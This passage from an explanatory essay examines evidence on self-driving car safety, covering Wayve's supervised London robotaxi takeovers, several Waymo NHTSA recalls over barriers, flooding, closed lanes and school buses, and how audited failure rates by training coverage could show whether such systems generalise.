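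Wayve began carrying passengers in London with Uber on 3 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, the companies were authorised to run 15 supervised vehicles, and an operator briefly took over at a junction during a demonstration. Eastern Eye's *Uber’s robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* describes another takeover, on a narrow street where the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open. The car had already braked sharply when the operator took over, and Wayve said its system would have coped.

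That may be true, but once the safety driver takes over, observers can't see what the car would have done. Wayve could replay the scene in a simulator without the takeover to check. Two press rides are also far too few to estimate how often safety drivers intervene.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo has driven much farther without a human at the wheel. American law requires it to report safety defects. The manufacturer writes each recall report, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes it. A Waymo recall is usually a software update.

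NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It mentions seven collisions identified in an NHTSA request and nine more that Waymo reported later. All occurred between December 2022 and December 2024, and none involved injuries. The cause is listed as "not reported", and the description attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, so it is unclear whether perception or planning failed.

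A recall over flooded roads identifies the stage more clearly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it may be unable to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covers 3,791 vehicles and describes an incident on 20 April 2026 involving an empty car. The defect resembles the failures in NeuroNCAP, where planners detected a vehicle and drove on. But the defect description gives no reason for the weak response, so the causes may differ.

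Construction zones on freeways have been harder to fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report's cause field is blank, but according to the defect description, the software may have either failed to recognise the zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards.

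Waymo updated all affected cars by 29 June. In November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo halted freeway driving across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The second recall suggests that the first update did not cover every way of entering a closed lane.

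The school-bus recall of December 2025 has a more specific explanation. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation that the software includes features to avoid holding up buses. While a car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and move it. This suggests a conflict between stopping for a bus and staying out of its way, with no sign of memorisation.

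NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. The update may not have been sufficient, since NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 after finding that most incidents had occurred after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

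Waymo's recalls show that a company's cars can still meet situations they handle badly after a very large amount of driving, and that a first fix may leave related cases unresolved. The recalls are not evidence about end-to-end planners, because none of these defect descriptions identifies Waymo's software as end-to-end.

NHTSA has also opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance, which BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says followed 58 incident reports. That number alone is not enough to determine the software's architecture, the cause of any incident, or how many incidents involved stationary objects.

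### What outsiders would need to know

Failure counts mean little unless we know how much driving they cover. Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra* cites Waymo data from June 2026 covering more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This figure is an average over all driving, so it can be excellent even if the cars often fail in a situation they rarely meet.

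The useful figure for a particular situation is the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of encounters. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 closed gates and chains by the end of 2024, 16 collisions would be a failure rate of 1.6%. With 100,000 encounters, it would be 0.016%. The recall report gives the number of collisions but not the number of encounters. The count of failures may also be incomplete. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought earlier school-bus incidents were likely, partly because the cars were driving 2 million miles a week.

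An absence of failures needs the same care. Suppose a car meets a completely blocked road once in 1,000 hours. A tour of 10,000 hours would include about ten such encounters, and if the car handled all ten, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would still be

$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 26\%$$

In the cities for which Wayve had no data, the tour would include only one or two encounters, if the hours were spread evenly.

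To judge whether a system generalises, outsiders would also need to know how well its training data covers the situation. For each scenario class, a developer could disclose how many separate encounters are in the training data, how many occurred on the road with a fixed software version, and how many collisions and interventions there were. The developer would also have to state whether it added training data after a failure. An independent auditor could check these figures while the recordings stay private.

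The auditor could then compare failure rates between classes of situations with many, few and no similar training encounters. The classes would have to be similarly difficult, because a rare situation may also be hard. If failures become much more common as coverage falls, the system still depends on familiar cases, however much it has driven. Low failure rates even in classes without coverage would give the company evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar situations, which it cannot get from a count of cities.
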